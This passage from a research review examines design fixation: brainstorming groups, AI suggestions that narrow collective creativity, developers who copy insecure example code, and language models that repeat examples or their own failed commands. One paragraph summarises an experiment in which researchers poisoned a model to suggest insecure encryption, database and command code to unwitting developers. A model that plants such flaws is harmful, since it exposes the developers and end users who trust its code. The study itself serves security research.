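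In the first experiment, half of the students saw the ideas of three other people in a chat window, and the rest worked alone. The nominal groups, formed by pooling the ideas of students who worked alone, produced more ideas and covered more categories than the chat groups.

In the second experiment, each student had one partner, who was secretly working for the researchers. The partner sent between one and 20 typical ideas from the most common categories, such as transport and food. Students who saw many of these ideas covered fewer categories, and their ideas were less novel. They rarely reached the uncommon categories that their partner had not mentioned. But the total number of ideas did not change significantly, so they must have had more ideas within each category. Memory blocking predicts this pattern. Since the partner suggested only typical ideas, the experiment doesn't show that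 an unusual suggestion would narrow people's thinking in the same way.

The third experiment tested the effect of a five-minute break spent on an unrelated task. Among students who had seen typical ideas in the first half of the session, those who took the break had 86% more ideas in the second half than those who carried on, and covered 57% more categories. The break made no difference to students who had not seen others' ideas. *An examination of fixation in brainstorming*, Kohn's dissertation on this work, describes the findings on breaks more cautiously, as mixed.

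Zhou, Zhai and colleagues (2019), in *Exposure to Ideas, Evaluation Apprehension, and Incubation Intervals in Collaborative Idea Generation*, separated the effect of seeing a partner's ideas from the effect of fearing judgment. They asked 80 pairs of students in China to suggest improvements to their university through a messaging app. Only some could see their partner's ideas, and half expected other participants to evaluate their own. Everyone knew they were working in a pair, so they all had a similar temptation to leave the work to their partner.

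Pairs who could see each other's ideas covered 12.6 categories on average, compared with 14.1 for pairs who could not. Fear of judgment had a larger effect, reducing the average from 15.1 categories to 11.7. Pairs who could see each other's ideas produced fewer ideas only when nobody expected to be judged (30, compared with 36), and seeing a partner's ideas did not affect novelty.

These results are also evidence against the sampling explanation, which is that examples reduce variety only by using up the obvious answers. If one partner suggested better food and the other therefore moved on to something else, the pair would cover more categories between them, not fewer.

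### Teams that work on designs

Design teams talk, sketch and often work together for months, so experiments with lists of suggestions may not apply to them. In *Collaborative Fixation in Early Problem Exploration and Ideation Workshops*, Laakso, Björklund and Kirjavainen (2016) examined how an early workshop in interdisciplinary student projects affected members' understanding of the problem and their ideas for solving it. They drew attention to cases in which one perspective dominated at the start. A team can therefore converge on a view of the problem as well as on a solution. If everyone leaves the first meeting thinking that the lid is the problem, they may all design lids even if they work separately afterwards.

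Colleagues can also help someone who is already stuck. In *Decomposing the Effect of Group Interaction on Group Problem Solving*, Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2017) suggest that talking aloud can make people perform worse, but that being interrupted by hearing someone else's idea can help them overcome fixation. A team could therefore fixate less than an individual if its members interrupt each other's unproductive lines of thought. However, *Individual and Group Performance on Insight Problems* points out that groups remember more than individuals, which could make it harder for them to forget a misleading idea.

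These findings conflict less if the effect of a colleague's idea depends on what the listener is already thinking. An obvious suggestion made early gives everyone the same starting point, but a different suggestion later can draw someone away from a failed approach. The task also matters, because a group solves a puzzle as soon as one member escapes the wrong approach, whereas a group that wants variety needs its members to pursue different ideas. No experiment here varied both the timing of the suggestion and the task, so this explanation remains untested.

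Groups may also be better at developing ideas than at finding them. In another 2011 study by Kohn and colleagues, summarised by the British Psychological Society, people combined existing ideas into new ones. When the existing ideas were rare, judges rated the combinations produced by groups as more novel and feasible than those produced by people working alone.

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Image Stimuli on Design Creativity*, found something similar when students designed playgrounds for children who use wheelchairs. Groups of three passed their sketches around in near silence and added to each other's work. Evaluators judged that teammates had contributed to the usefulness of 16 of the 18 final designs, but to the novelty of only 8. No students worked alone for comparison, so the study can't show whether the teams fixated more or less than individuals.

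### Changing how people share ideas

Working alone first is the most direct remedy, because people write down their own ideas before seeing anyone else's. The group can then meet to combine and improve the ideas, which suits the strengths that Kohn and Gong found. People may still fixate on their own first ideas, but they are unlikely to all fixate on the same one.

In brainwriting, people write ideas down and pass them around instead of saying them aloud. This removes the wait to speak, and leaving names off the sheets may reduce the fear of judgment. Diehl and Stroebe thought writing would help because people can hold only a few ideas in mind while they wait. But brainwriting still exposes people to others' ideas, so it should help less with fixation than with waiting. The students in Gong and colleagues' study used brainwriting, and some said they had stuck to their first ideas, partly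 because time was short.

A group can also delay sharing by exchanging ideas only at intervals, but in *The Effects of Interaction Frequency*, groups that exchanged ideas infrequently did worse than both nominal groups and groups that exchanged ideas frequently. Members of the frequent groups felt more interrupted and less able to concentrate, so people's impressions of a session may be a poor guide to its results. The evidence is stronger for working alone for one long period than for exchanging ideas occasionally throughout a session.

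### When everyone consults the same source

Nominal groups do well because their members search their memories independently. If they all consult the same source, they lose some of that independence even though they never meet. The invented example below shows what can happen when an AI system gives three designers the same three suggestions: a lid, a valve and a twisting rim.

| | Working alone | After the same AI suggestions |
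|---|---|---|
| Designer A | lid, valve, heavy base | lid, valve, twisting rim, heavy base |
| Designer B | lid, twisting rim, sponge | lid, valve, twisting rim, sponge |
| Designer C | lid, sealed bag, tilting holder | lid, valve, twisting rim, sealed bag |
| Different kinds in total | 7 | 6 |

Each designer now has four kinds of idea instead of three, but the group as a whole has six instead of seven. Designers could not notice this loss by looking only at their own work.

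*Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine* found this convergence with ordinary web searches. Students who could use Google listed more uses for an umbrella on average than those who could not (9.7 against 7.8). But when the lists were pooled into nominal groups of nine or more students, the groups without Google had more distinct uses. About a fifth of the Google users listed the same first three uses in the same order.

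In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found a similar pattern with a language model. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group had no help, another could request one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had used AI.

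| Compared with writers who had no AI | Up to one AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | 5.4% higher | 8.1% higher |
| Usefulness rating | 3.7% higher | 9.0% higher |
| Similarity to other stories in the group (0 to 100) | 0.87 points higher | 0.72 points higher |

Writers who had scored lower on a word test of creativity beforehand gained the most. The rise in similarity was roughly a tenth of the range of scores among stories written without AI, which spanned only about eight points. Stories written with AI were also about 5% more similar to the AI's ideas than unaided stories were. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer does better with AI while the stories as a whole become less varied.

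Each person wrote only one story, so the experiment could not measure variety within a person's work. The umbrella experiment is better evidence on that point because each student listed several uses.

Using AI does not always bring the individual gains that Doshi and Hauser found. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI and another with ChatGPT the next day. When the AI did the planning and writing and students mainly approved the results, the stories were less varied as a set than those of students who planned their own story or worked with the AI throughout. They were also of lower overall quality than the stories of students who worked with the AI throughout.

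### Which part of the work the AI supplies

Later studies mostly find the same loss of variety, but its size depends on how people use the AI. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research in which human essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4 essays did. GPT-4 wrote its essays without human help, so the comparison shows what happens when people copy the AI's work rather than adapt it.

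Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, found that when people used AI to help write metaphors, the part the AI supplied became more uniform. When the AI suggested the metaphors, people's metaphors became more alike, although raters thought them more creative. When people invented their own and the AI only helped to explain them, the metaphors stayed about as varied as those written without AI, but the metaphors and explanations taken together were less varied than the work of people without AI.

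Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, seem to contradict the first of these results. They collected short stories and scientific hypotheses, such as reasons why stars might be disappearing from the sky. When the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the final text, the hypotheses were more varied than those people wrote without AI, and the stories were only slightly less varied. The results may differ because these participants had to write their own answers, while Dong and Yakura's received complete metaphors they could use. Nguyen and colleagues also measured variety with embeddings of the whole text, so differences in wording could have hidden some similarity between the ideas.

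The number of people who use the AI matters as well. Nguyen and colleagues define variety as the average difference between two randomly chosen pieces of work. If a share x of people use the AI, then:

variety = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × M

Suppose two pieces of writing differ by 0.60 on average if both were written without AI, by 0.40 if both were written with it, and by 0.70 if only one was. Variety, the average difference across the whole group, is then 0.60 if nobody uses AI, rises to 0.625 if a quarter of people do, and falls to 0.40 if everyone does. The first few users add ideas that others would not have had, but later users mostly repeat them. Several of the curves that Nguyen and colleagues calculated from their data had a peak like this. They simulated different levels of use by mixing work from separate groups, so they did not observe people choosing whether to use AI.

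### Making the shared source more varied

Some of the uniformity comes from giving everyone the same model with the same instructions. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment with 300 plots from ten AI personas (descriptions of characters for the model to adopt). Writers who received these plots produced stories about as varied as those written without AI. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found more variety in most cases when the AI drew on five models and many personas.

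In *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, Azad and Baten (2026) compared unaided people with three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on stories, advertising slogans and uses for everyday objects. With ordinary prompts, all three models produced less varied work than people. Personas and sampling with more randomness narrowed the gap. But personas do not make a model a full substitute for a varied group of people. When Dong and Yakura gave models the backgrounds of their real participants, every simulated set of metaphors was less varied than every human one.

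An AI system can also add variety to a group by joining it as a member. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), players searched for a good answer after seeing the best guess so far. Groups that mixed people with AI agents did better than groups of only people or only AI agents. Mixing two different AI models also helped, but less than mixing AI with people.

People who use AI separately may be able to reduce convergence the same way people in a meeting can, by thinking of their own ideas first. Dong and Yakura cite two recent studies in which people who did this before turning to a language model kept more original ideas than people who started with the model.

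## Developers who copy insecure example code

Programmers constantly look up examples, and a copied flaw is easier to identify in a program than in a sketch. Someone scoring a drawing of a cup has to judge whether it would leak, but a code reviewer can point to the particular lines that cause a security flaw. Researchers can search for those lines in finished products as well as watch people work in a laboratory.

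### From a forum post to a finished app

When a banking app connects to the bank's server, the server sends a certificate, a digital document that links the server's name to a cryptographic key. The app should check that a recognised authority issued the certificate and that it names the bank's server. Without these checks, an attacker who intercepts the connection can pose as the bank and read everything the customer sends.

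During development, the checks can make the app show an error and refuse to connect, because a test server may have a certificate that no recognised authority issued. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, a developer can find a few lines of code that replace the app's certificate checker with an empty one. An empty checker never reports a problem, so the error disappears and the app accepts every certificate. The app still works normally with the bank's real server, so ordinary testing won't reveal the flaw if the developer leaves those lines in the finished app.

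Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, searched for this and other snippets in 1,305,820 free Android apps. They collected 3,834 different security-related snippets from the website, labelled 1,360 by hand, and used these to train a program that classified the whole set. The program classed 1,161 snippets (30%) as insecure. The researchers then searched the apps for code with the same structure, constants and security functions as a snippet.

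They found matches in 200,672 apps (15.4%), and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet. Most contained the same one, the empty certificate checker, which appeared in 180,388 apps. All the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941.

The empty checker is also the hardest example to trace to its source. It has no content to compare, so the researchers recognised it by the standard names of its parts. A developer who wrote one without ever visiting Stack Overflow would produce the same match. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that some code could have reached both the website and the apps from a third source. They note that snippets with more views appeared in more apps, as we would expect if developers copied them. But a common problem could also attract more views and lead many developers to write similar code independently.

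Developers may also have had few safe examples to choose from. Every custom certificate checker among the hand-labelled snippets was empty. Few snippets for hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint, were insecure. Among apps with a matching hash snippet, 4,012 had a secure one and 14 had an insecure one. This suggests that what developers copy depends heavily on what others have posted.

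### The same tasks with different sources

A survey of apps has no control group, so it cannot show what developers would have written without the website. In *You Get Where You're Looking for*, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2016) assigned 54 Android developers, most of them students, to four groups with different information sources. One group could use only Stack Overflow, another only the official Android documentation, and a third only two books. The fourth could use any website as well as the books.

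Everyone had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four tasks, such as storing a user's password or connecting to a server with a mismatched certificate. The researchers had checked that every source contained a secure solution to each task. They did not mention security in the introduction or instructions, although two of the tasks implied it. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) give these results for the solutions that worked:

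| Source | Working solutions scored | Secure | Share secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 51% |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 66% |
| Books | 37 | 27 | 73% |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 86% |

Solutions from the documentation and book groups were significantly more likely to be secure than those from the Stack Overflow group. But the documentation group completed 40% of its tasks, compared with 67% for the Stack Overflow group and 66% for the book group. The documentation and Stack Overflow groups each produced 18 working, secure solutions, but the Stack Overflow group also produced 17 insecure ones, compared with three from the documentation group.

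The shares probably exaggerate how much the documentation improved security, because some people in that group never got anything working and might have written insecure code if they had. Comparing Stack Overflow with the books is fairer, because those two groups completed about the same number of tasks.

Participants did not always find the secure answers on Stack Overflow. They opened 41 discussions relevant to their tasks, 20 of which contained working code. In ten of those 20, all of the code was insecure, and only three of the ten discussed the security risks.

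### Warnings and safer examples

Fischer and colleagues found that insecure snippets with warnings beside them appeared in apps more often than insecure snippets without warnings. The empty certificate checker had warnings. The finding doesn't show that warnings encourage copying, because popular posts attract more comments of every kind, including warnings. Insecure answers with a warning averaged about 16,500 views, compared with 10,000 for those without one.

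Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding who sees a warning. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) did this with 76 freelance developers in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*. They examined requests for secure code, published guidelines for storing passwords, and warnings about insecure AI advice.

Safer examples could help developers who don't know how to correct a flaw. Acar and colleagues recommend that official documentation include secure code that developers can copy. Some of their participants who could use only books or documentation could explain the right solution but could not turn it into working code. An earlier study of password storage by Naiakshina and colleagues found that copying and pasting had a positive effect on security.

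### Early experiments with AI assistants

An AI coding assistant can write an example for the exact task a developer is working on, which removes much of the work of adapting a forum post. In 2022, two experiments with Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, reached different conclusions about how using an assistant affects the security of code.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave an AI assistant to 33 people, while another 14 worked without one. Both groups could search the web. On four of five security-related tasks, a smaller share of the AI group wrote secure solutions. For example, 12% of the AI group wrote a secure function for opening files only within a permitted folder, compared with 29% of the control group.

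The evidence is less clear for SQL injection, an attack in which someone enters text that a program mistakenly runs as a database command. The paper's text reports this weakness in 36% of the AI group's solutions and 7% of the control group's, a significant difference. But its results table lists 21% of the control group's solutions as insecure, and a gap between 21% and 36% could easily be due to chance with so few people. Across all tasks, the AI group's disadvantage narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after the researchers adjusted for experience (p = 0.056).

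*Lost at C* (Sandoval et al., 2022) found that AI suggestions had little effect on code security. In the study, 58 students had two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, and half of them received AI suggestions. The AI group had slightly fewer security bugs per line of code. Suggestions, including ones that students edited, supplied 34% of that group's code and 36% of its bugs, so the AI's code was about as buggy as the students' own.

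The researchers also traced one bug from suggestion to finished program. The program needs its own copy of each item's name, but the flawed code stores only the name's memory address. If another part of the program frees that memory, the name in the list is no longer reliable. This bug was in the final code of 24 students who had AI help. For 17 of them, it appeared in a suggestion before it appeared in their code. But four of the 24 never accepted a suggestion containing the bug, so some students would probably have made the mistake anyway.

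The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Perry and colleagues also included one task in C and found no clear difference in security on it. Students in the other experiment had much more time, and they all used a language that requires careful memory handling with or without an AI's help.

Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, came closer to a fixation experiment by planting flaws in the suggestions. They trained a model to produce insecure code for encrypting data, querying a database and running a system command. Professional developers, who were not told about the flaws, used the model in one of two forms or worked without it. Those who used it were more likely to write insecure code. This is good evidence that flawed suggestions cause flawed programs, but only 30 developers took part, and none received sound suggestions for comparison.

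### Newer experiments and field data

More recent experiments have found no clear overall harm from AI assistants. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, asked 159 freelance developers to write part of a web application and pay attention to security. They assigned each developer to work without AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini, or with the paid version. The table shows how often each flaw appeared in the 138 programs that worked.

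| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Pages that can run code entered by a user | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Missing checks on what users enter | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Accepting requests forged by another website | 96% | 93% | 96% |

Average security scores, on a scale from 0 to 5, were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. These differences were not significant, but the improvement in password storage is probably real. A simple test comparing the published percentages for developers with and without AI gives a p-value of about 0.01. The improvement may be because Gemini usually suggested a sound way to store passwords, so copying its suggestion made the program more secure.

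Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested the certificate problem directly in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*. They gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant then running on GPT-4o, and one without AI. They told the developers that security would be assessed.

One task was to connect securely to a server. All the solutions worked, but none was fully secure. Two of the 22 developers without Copilot and one of the 22 with it switched off the certificate check completely. Nobody in either group added a check that the name on the certificate matched the server.

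This flaw is a part that developers left out, like the overflow device missing from Jansson and Smith's measuring cup. But the control group omitted the part just as often, so the omission is not evidence that Copilot caused fixation.

In the other task, developers wrote a program that gets a user's permission to read data from their Google account. Copilot raised the share of working solutions from 45% to 91% and cut the average time from 62 to 23 minutes. With or without Copilot, every solution assessed for security lacked several recommended protections. As with Stack Overflow, a source that helps more people finish can put more insecure programs into use even if it doesn't make each one less secure.

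Copilot fixed some of the flaws when asked to check its work. One developer told it to act as a security expert, and it still produced code that accepted every certificate, with a note to replace that part before real use. When the developer asked it to double-check the security, it corrected the flaw. Mousavi and colleagues later added a similar request to the saved conversations. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified security protocol, but only 42% of the missing name checks. It did not address several of the missing protections in the Google task.

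There is less evidence from everyday work. A study by Fu and colleagues, cited by Mousavi and colleagues, found security weaknesses in about 30% of the AI-generated snippets it examined in projects on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. This shows that developers keep some flawed AI code, but not whether they would have written safer code themselves.

### Ignorance, time, trust and the brief

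Many developers lack security knowledge, which may be why they copy flaws without recognising them. In the server task, every solution was insecure, but only three developers without Copilot and one with it said that theirs was. Knowledge also seems to affect what people copy. In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, people without security experience copied 22% of the assistant's outputs for the encryption task, while those with experience copied 9%.

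But some participants in the Android experiment knew they were using insecure code. One called a snippet "a very bad idea" and used it anyway. Another said that nobody should do this in a real app, but did it in the experiment. They were not fixated in Jansson and Smith's sense either, because they knew what they were doing. They may have reasonably decided that a laboratory exercise did not need production-quality security.

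Time pressure probably contributed to the Android results. People who could use any source often began with the official documentation, then copied code from Stack Overflow as the time limit approached. But lack of time doesn't explain the missing name check in the Java experiment well. Developers had two hours for both tasks and finished the server task in 14 minutes on average with Copilot and 26 without it.

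People may also copy code because they trust its source. Perry and colleagues found that participants who wrote insecure solutions trusted the assistant more than those who wrote secure ones did. Trust could have made them check less, or they could have trusted the assistant because they didn't notice its mistakes. In the Android experiment, participants were more likely to consider the books and official documentation correct than Stack Overflow. Many of those who could choose any source still took code from Stack Overflow, so ready-made code seems to have mattered more to them than the source's reputation.

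A developer may treat security as outside the task if the brief doesn't mention it. On 79% of the tasks in the Android experiment, participants said nothing about security while thinking aloud. On the password-storage task, 16 people mentioned it, and all seven of their working solutions were secure. *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that explicit security instructions can lead developers who use AI towards secure solutions.

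The brief can't be the whole explanation, because developers in both 2026 experiments with Gemini and Copilot knew that security mattered and most still left serious flaws. It also doesn't explain the differences between sources in the Android experiment, where all four groups had the same instructions and considered security about equally often.

These results suggest that developers often copy insecure code because it works and they don't know what is wrong with it. Pressure to finish and a brief that doesn't mention security make this more likely. Fixation may also contribute, but none of these experiments isolates its effect.

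### Testing whether an example narrows the search

To show fixation, researchers would need evidence that an example kept developers from a secure solution they could otherwise have found. The evidence on how developers search is mixed. Android developers restricted to Stack Overflow visited an average of 53 pages, compared with 35 for those restricted to the documentation, so they did not just stop at the first example. But they often opened unhelpful pages and started again, and a page count doesn't show what they did after finding code that worked.

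AI assistants may shorten the search further. In the file-access task, some people found the secure method while searching the web, and Perry and colleagues suggest that those with the assistant may have been less likely to search. They did not test whether searching less caused the difference in security.

A stronger experiment would recruit developers who can recognise the flaw and have shown that they can write a secure version. The brief would require security and allow plenty of time. The researchers would randomly assign each developer to receive an insecure example, a secure version of it, or no example. They would record every search the developers made and every approach they tried.

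Fixation would be a good explanation if developers with the insecure example tried fewer approaches and missed the secure solution more often than the control group. Results from the group with the secure example would show whether any working code limits the approaches developers try, even when copying it does no harm. The researchers could then ask developers who had copied the flaw to start again without that code, much as the chess researchers moved a bishop to rule out the familiar win. If most of them then wrote a secure version without new information, lack of knowledge could not explain their first attempt.

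## Language models that copy the examples they are given

Language models also work from examples. A user may put a finished answer in the prompt to show what kind of answer they want, and a coding agent (a model that reads files, writes code and runs commands) sees whatever code a project already contains. If models respond to examples as people do, the research on design fixation leads to four predictions:

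- Models use an example's features more often than they would without the example.
- They copy flaws as well as useful features.
- Telling them not to copy often fails.
- They copy a feature that all the examples share more than a feature of only one.

The last prediction is the least certain, because it comes from the simple retrieval model and not from a direct test on people.

### How an example affects the next word

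A language model writes one token at a time, and a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = e^zᵢ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^zₙ)

This has the same form as the retrieval model for people, with e^z in place of an idea's strength. Suppose a model is describing a cup and five words are equally likely to come next. An example in the prompt adds 1.39 to the score of one of them, "mouthpiece". Since e^1.39 is about 4, "mouthpiece" becomes four times as likely as each of the other words, and its probability rises from 20% to 50%.

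Some of this increase can come from induction heads, attention circuits that continue a repeated sequence. Attention is the part of a model that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. If the prompt contains "rotating mouthpiece" and the model has just written "rotating", an induction head finds the earlier "rotating" and raises the score of the token that came after it. Other circuits suppress copying, so how much the model copies depends on the balance between the two kinds of circuit.

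A model continues a sequence in the same way whether the sequence describes a good part or a faulty one, which is a reason to expect models to copy flaws. But this kind of copying reproduces exact wording, so by itself it does not explain how a model could borrow an idea and describe it in new words.

### Small models that repeat their own failed actions

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how a record of a mistake changes the chance that a model repeats it. When an AI agent misuses a tool such as a calendar program, the software running the agent usually adds the failed command and the error message to the text the model reads next. Developers expect the error message to make the model less likely to repeat the mistake.

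Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), all released in August 2026 or earlier. In one set of tasks, the models used twelve simulated office tools. In the other, three models repaired short Python programs and received Python's own error messages. To show every model the same mistakes, Gumaan made the failed actions by altering correct ones, for example by leaving out a required detail or misspelling a tool's name.

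The main measure is the corrective gain of a failure record:

corrective gain = log P(failed action, before the attempt) − log P(failed action, after the record of its failure)

A positive gain means the record made the failed action less likely, as developers intend. All six models had a negative gain. In the office tasks, the gain averaged −17.38 nats per action (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms), or −1.03 nats per token. Each token of the failed action therefore became about 2.8 times as likely on average (e^1.03 ≈ 2.8). The gain per token was similar for the Python programs, although they were much longer.

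Any exact command is very unlikely at first, so even a large increase in its probability might not change what a model writes. Gumaan therefore compared the failed command with the correct command and two other wrong ones. The failed command's share of the four commands' combined probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

Gumaan also checked what the models would write if they always chose the most likely token. On average, they would have repeated the failed command exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. The rates were 43%, 41% and 27% for the three SmolLM2 models, 3% for one other model and zero for the remaining two.

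To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement of the command. The command's wording alone accounted for 83% of the effect. Marking the command as a failure made repetition slightly more likely in the office tasks and slightly less likely in the Python tasks, so the models made some use of Python's error messages.

Telling the models not to repeat failed commands did not measurably change these probabilities (0.07 nats, with a margin of error of about 0.14). Describing the failure without quoting the command reduced the effect by 76%, and exact repeats fell to zero in five models and 2% in the sixth. A bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the command's wording, not from the quality of the description.

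In a further test, one model with about 500 million parameters worked through 24 office tasks and made its own mistakes.

| What the model received after a failure | Failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Failed command and error message | 31% | 42% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat it | 24% | 58% |
| Description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
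| No record of the attempt | 80% | 33% |
| Failed command and error message, with exact repeats blocked | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the failed attempt led to the most repetition because the model always chose the most likely token, so the same text produced the same command again. Blocking exact repeats reduced repetition the most, but the model did not solve more tasks. In one task, the model kept its faulty command and added pieces of the error message to it.

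The instruction's effect on repetition was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but the model solved more tasks with it. Gumaan doesn't firmly explain why. The study tested one model on 24 tasks, so the result mainly shows that repetition and success can change separately.

These were small models repeating their own actions, which is different from a large model copying someone else's example. In the one family with several sizes, the effect shrank from 23.9 nats in the smallest model to 13.9 in the largest, because the larger models copied less. A trend line through all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. But leaving out one model at a time gave estimates from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan warns against relying on the 38 billion figure.

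### Mistakes in the prompts of larger models

Larger models can also do worse after making mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) studied long series of simple steps and found that a model's earlier errors led to further errors. Prompting the model to check its work did not fully solve the problem. A 12-billion-parameter model performed better when it could see only its most recent steps.

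Larger models still showed this effect, but models that reasoned before answering did not, according to a summary of the research in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026). This suggests that Gumaan's results may not apply to current reasoning models. However, the two studies measured different things, since a model can make more errors after an error without copying the first one.

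*Pigeonholing* (2026) measured more directly how often models copy particular errors. The researchers gave seven open-weight models hard multiple-choice science questions, preceded by text that contained wrong answers. Some of these answers appeared as the user's mistakes and others as the model's own. More than 75% of the models' incorrect answers matched a mistake in the text. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer, even when it was wrong.

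The researchers chose the planted mistakes at random, so the matches did not arise just because the models already favoured those errors, but some would still occur by chance. If a question has three wrong options and one appears in the text, a model choosing among the three at random would match it in a third of its incorrect answers. If two appear, two thirds would match. The 75% figure is good evidence of copying only if few of the wrong options appeared in the text.

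### Flawed code in a project

Coding agents are a closer parallel to the human experiments, because the code already in a project acts as an example solution. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) compared agents working in versions of a project that differed only in how secure the related code was. The researchers also measured how often agents wrote secure code without such examples, the equivalent of a control group. They concluded that agents carry vulnerabilities from existing code into new code.

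The control matters because secure examples can help. Suppose a hypothetical agent writes secure code in 60% of tasks when it has no related code to follow, 75% when the related code is secure and 40% when it is insecure. The gap between the two kinds of example is 35 percentage points, of which 20 are harm from the insecure code and 15 are benefit from the secure code.

*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested models on completing code from projects with a history of bugs. Its results are harder to attribute to the prompt, because a model that reproduces a bug may have copied it from the surrounding code or learned during training to write it in similar code. Researchers can separate these explanations by correcting the surrounding code and running the model again.

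### Telling a model what to avoid

People have sometimes copied an example's flaws despite being warned about them, and language models sometimes use words that a prompt forbids. In an example from *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), models often answer "Paris" when asked to name the capital of France without using that word. Bans failed more often when the question called more strongly for the forbidden word. Successful bans lowered the word's probability substantially, while failed bans lowered it much less or not at all.

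Other tests found that bans usually work, though not reliably. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models played a version of the game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using it or certain related words. When the models weren't given the list of banned words, 25% to 34% of their descriptions happened to avoid those words. With the list, 72% did so with reasoning switched off, and the rate was higher with reasoning on.

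The results are compatible if a ban on a word competes with everything else that makes the word likely. An example in the prompt would be one more thing making it likely. But neither study included an example solution, and avoiding a word is easier to check than avoiding a design principle. A model could leave out the word "mouthpiece" and still describe the same part as a drinking spout.

### Examples and the variety of ideas

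Experiments on idea generation are closer to the original design tasks, and they provide little evidence that examples do harm. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* reports a test in which a March 2023 version of GPT-4 produced 200 ideas for products that college students might buy. For half of the ideas, the prompt included six examples that had scored well in earlier classes.

| 100 ideas in each set | No examples | Six examples |
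|---|---|---|
| Average purchase intent | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| Average novelty rating | 36.7% | 36.1% |
| Average similarity between ideas | 0.414 | 0.428 |
| Ideas among the 40 best of 400 | 15 | 20 |

Students wrote 200 of the 400 ideas and five of the best 40. The examples made GPT-4's ideas slightly but significantly more similar to each other. This change was far smaller than the gap between GPT-4 and the students, whose ideas had an average similarity of 0.221. The increase in purchase intent was just short of statistical significance, and the difference in the number of top ideas could easily be due to chance.

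The researchers checked that GPT-4 had not just edited the six examples. They did not count the features it borrowed, so the test cannot show whether the small loss of variety came from copying. The examples were also good ones, so the test cannot show whether GPT-4 would copy flaws.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on 12 more recent models, described in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked each model for creative uses for a plastic bottle, using ten versions of the prompt and running each version 100 times. One version included the example of a bottle that holds yarn and dispenses it without tangles.

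The example did not significantly change the ideas' average originality. The models may still have copied it, but Haase and colleagues did not measure how often they repeated the yarn idea or suggested other kinds of storage. The models produced about 48 ideas per response on average, so one or two copies would hardly affect the originality score.

A prompt that told the models to avoid generic ideas such as "holding water" raised originality. Like the successful warning in the car-tyre experiment, it named common uses. But it also asked for unusual ideas and varied themes, so the prohibition may not have caused the improvement.

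When Haase and colleagues told models not to use titles or colons, the models converged on the same phrases, and the share of unique ideas fell by 5.9 percentage points. A formatting instruction can therefore reduce variety even when the prompt contains no example solution, although some of this loss was in wording rather than ideas.

None of these studies directly tested whether models copy a feature more when all the examples share it. The nearest evidence comes from Gumaan, who recorded the same failed command more than once. Compared with a single failure, two failures made another repeat more likely by 3.3 nats and three by 4.0, so the third failure added much less than the second. This supports the prediction for exact repetition, but several different designs that share one feature might have a different effect.

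### Habits learned in training

A model can also repeat familiar ideas when its prompt contains no examples, so removing examples cannot prevent all repetition. In the product-idea experiments, for instance, the model o3-mini suggested a disproportionate number of desk organisers without any examples in its prompt. Some researchers call this fixation too. *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* defines the term broadly and attributes the problem mainly to imbalances in training data.

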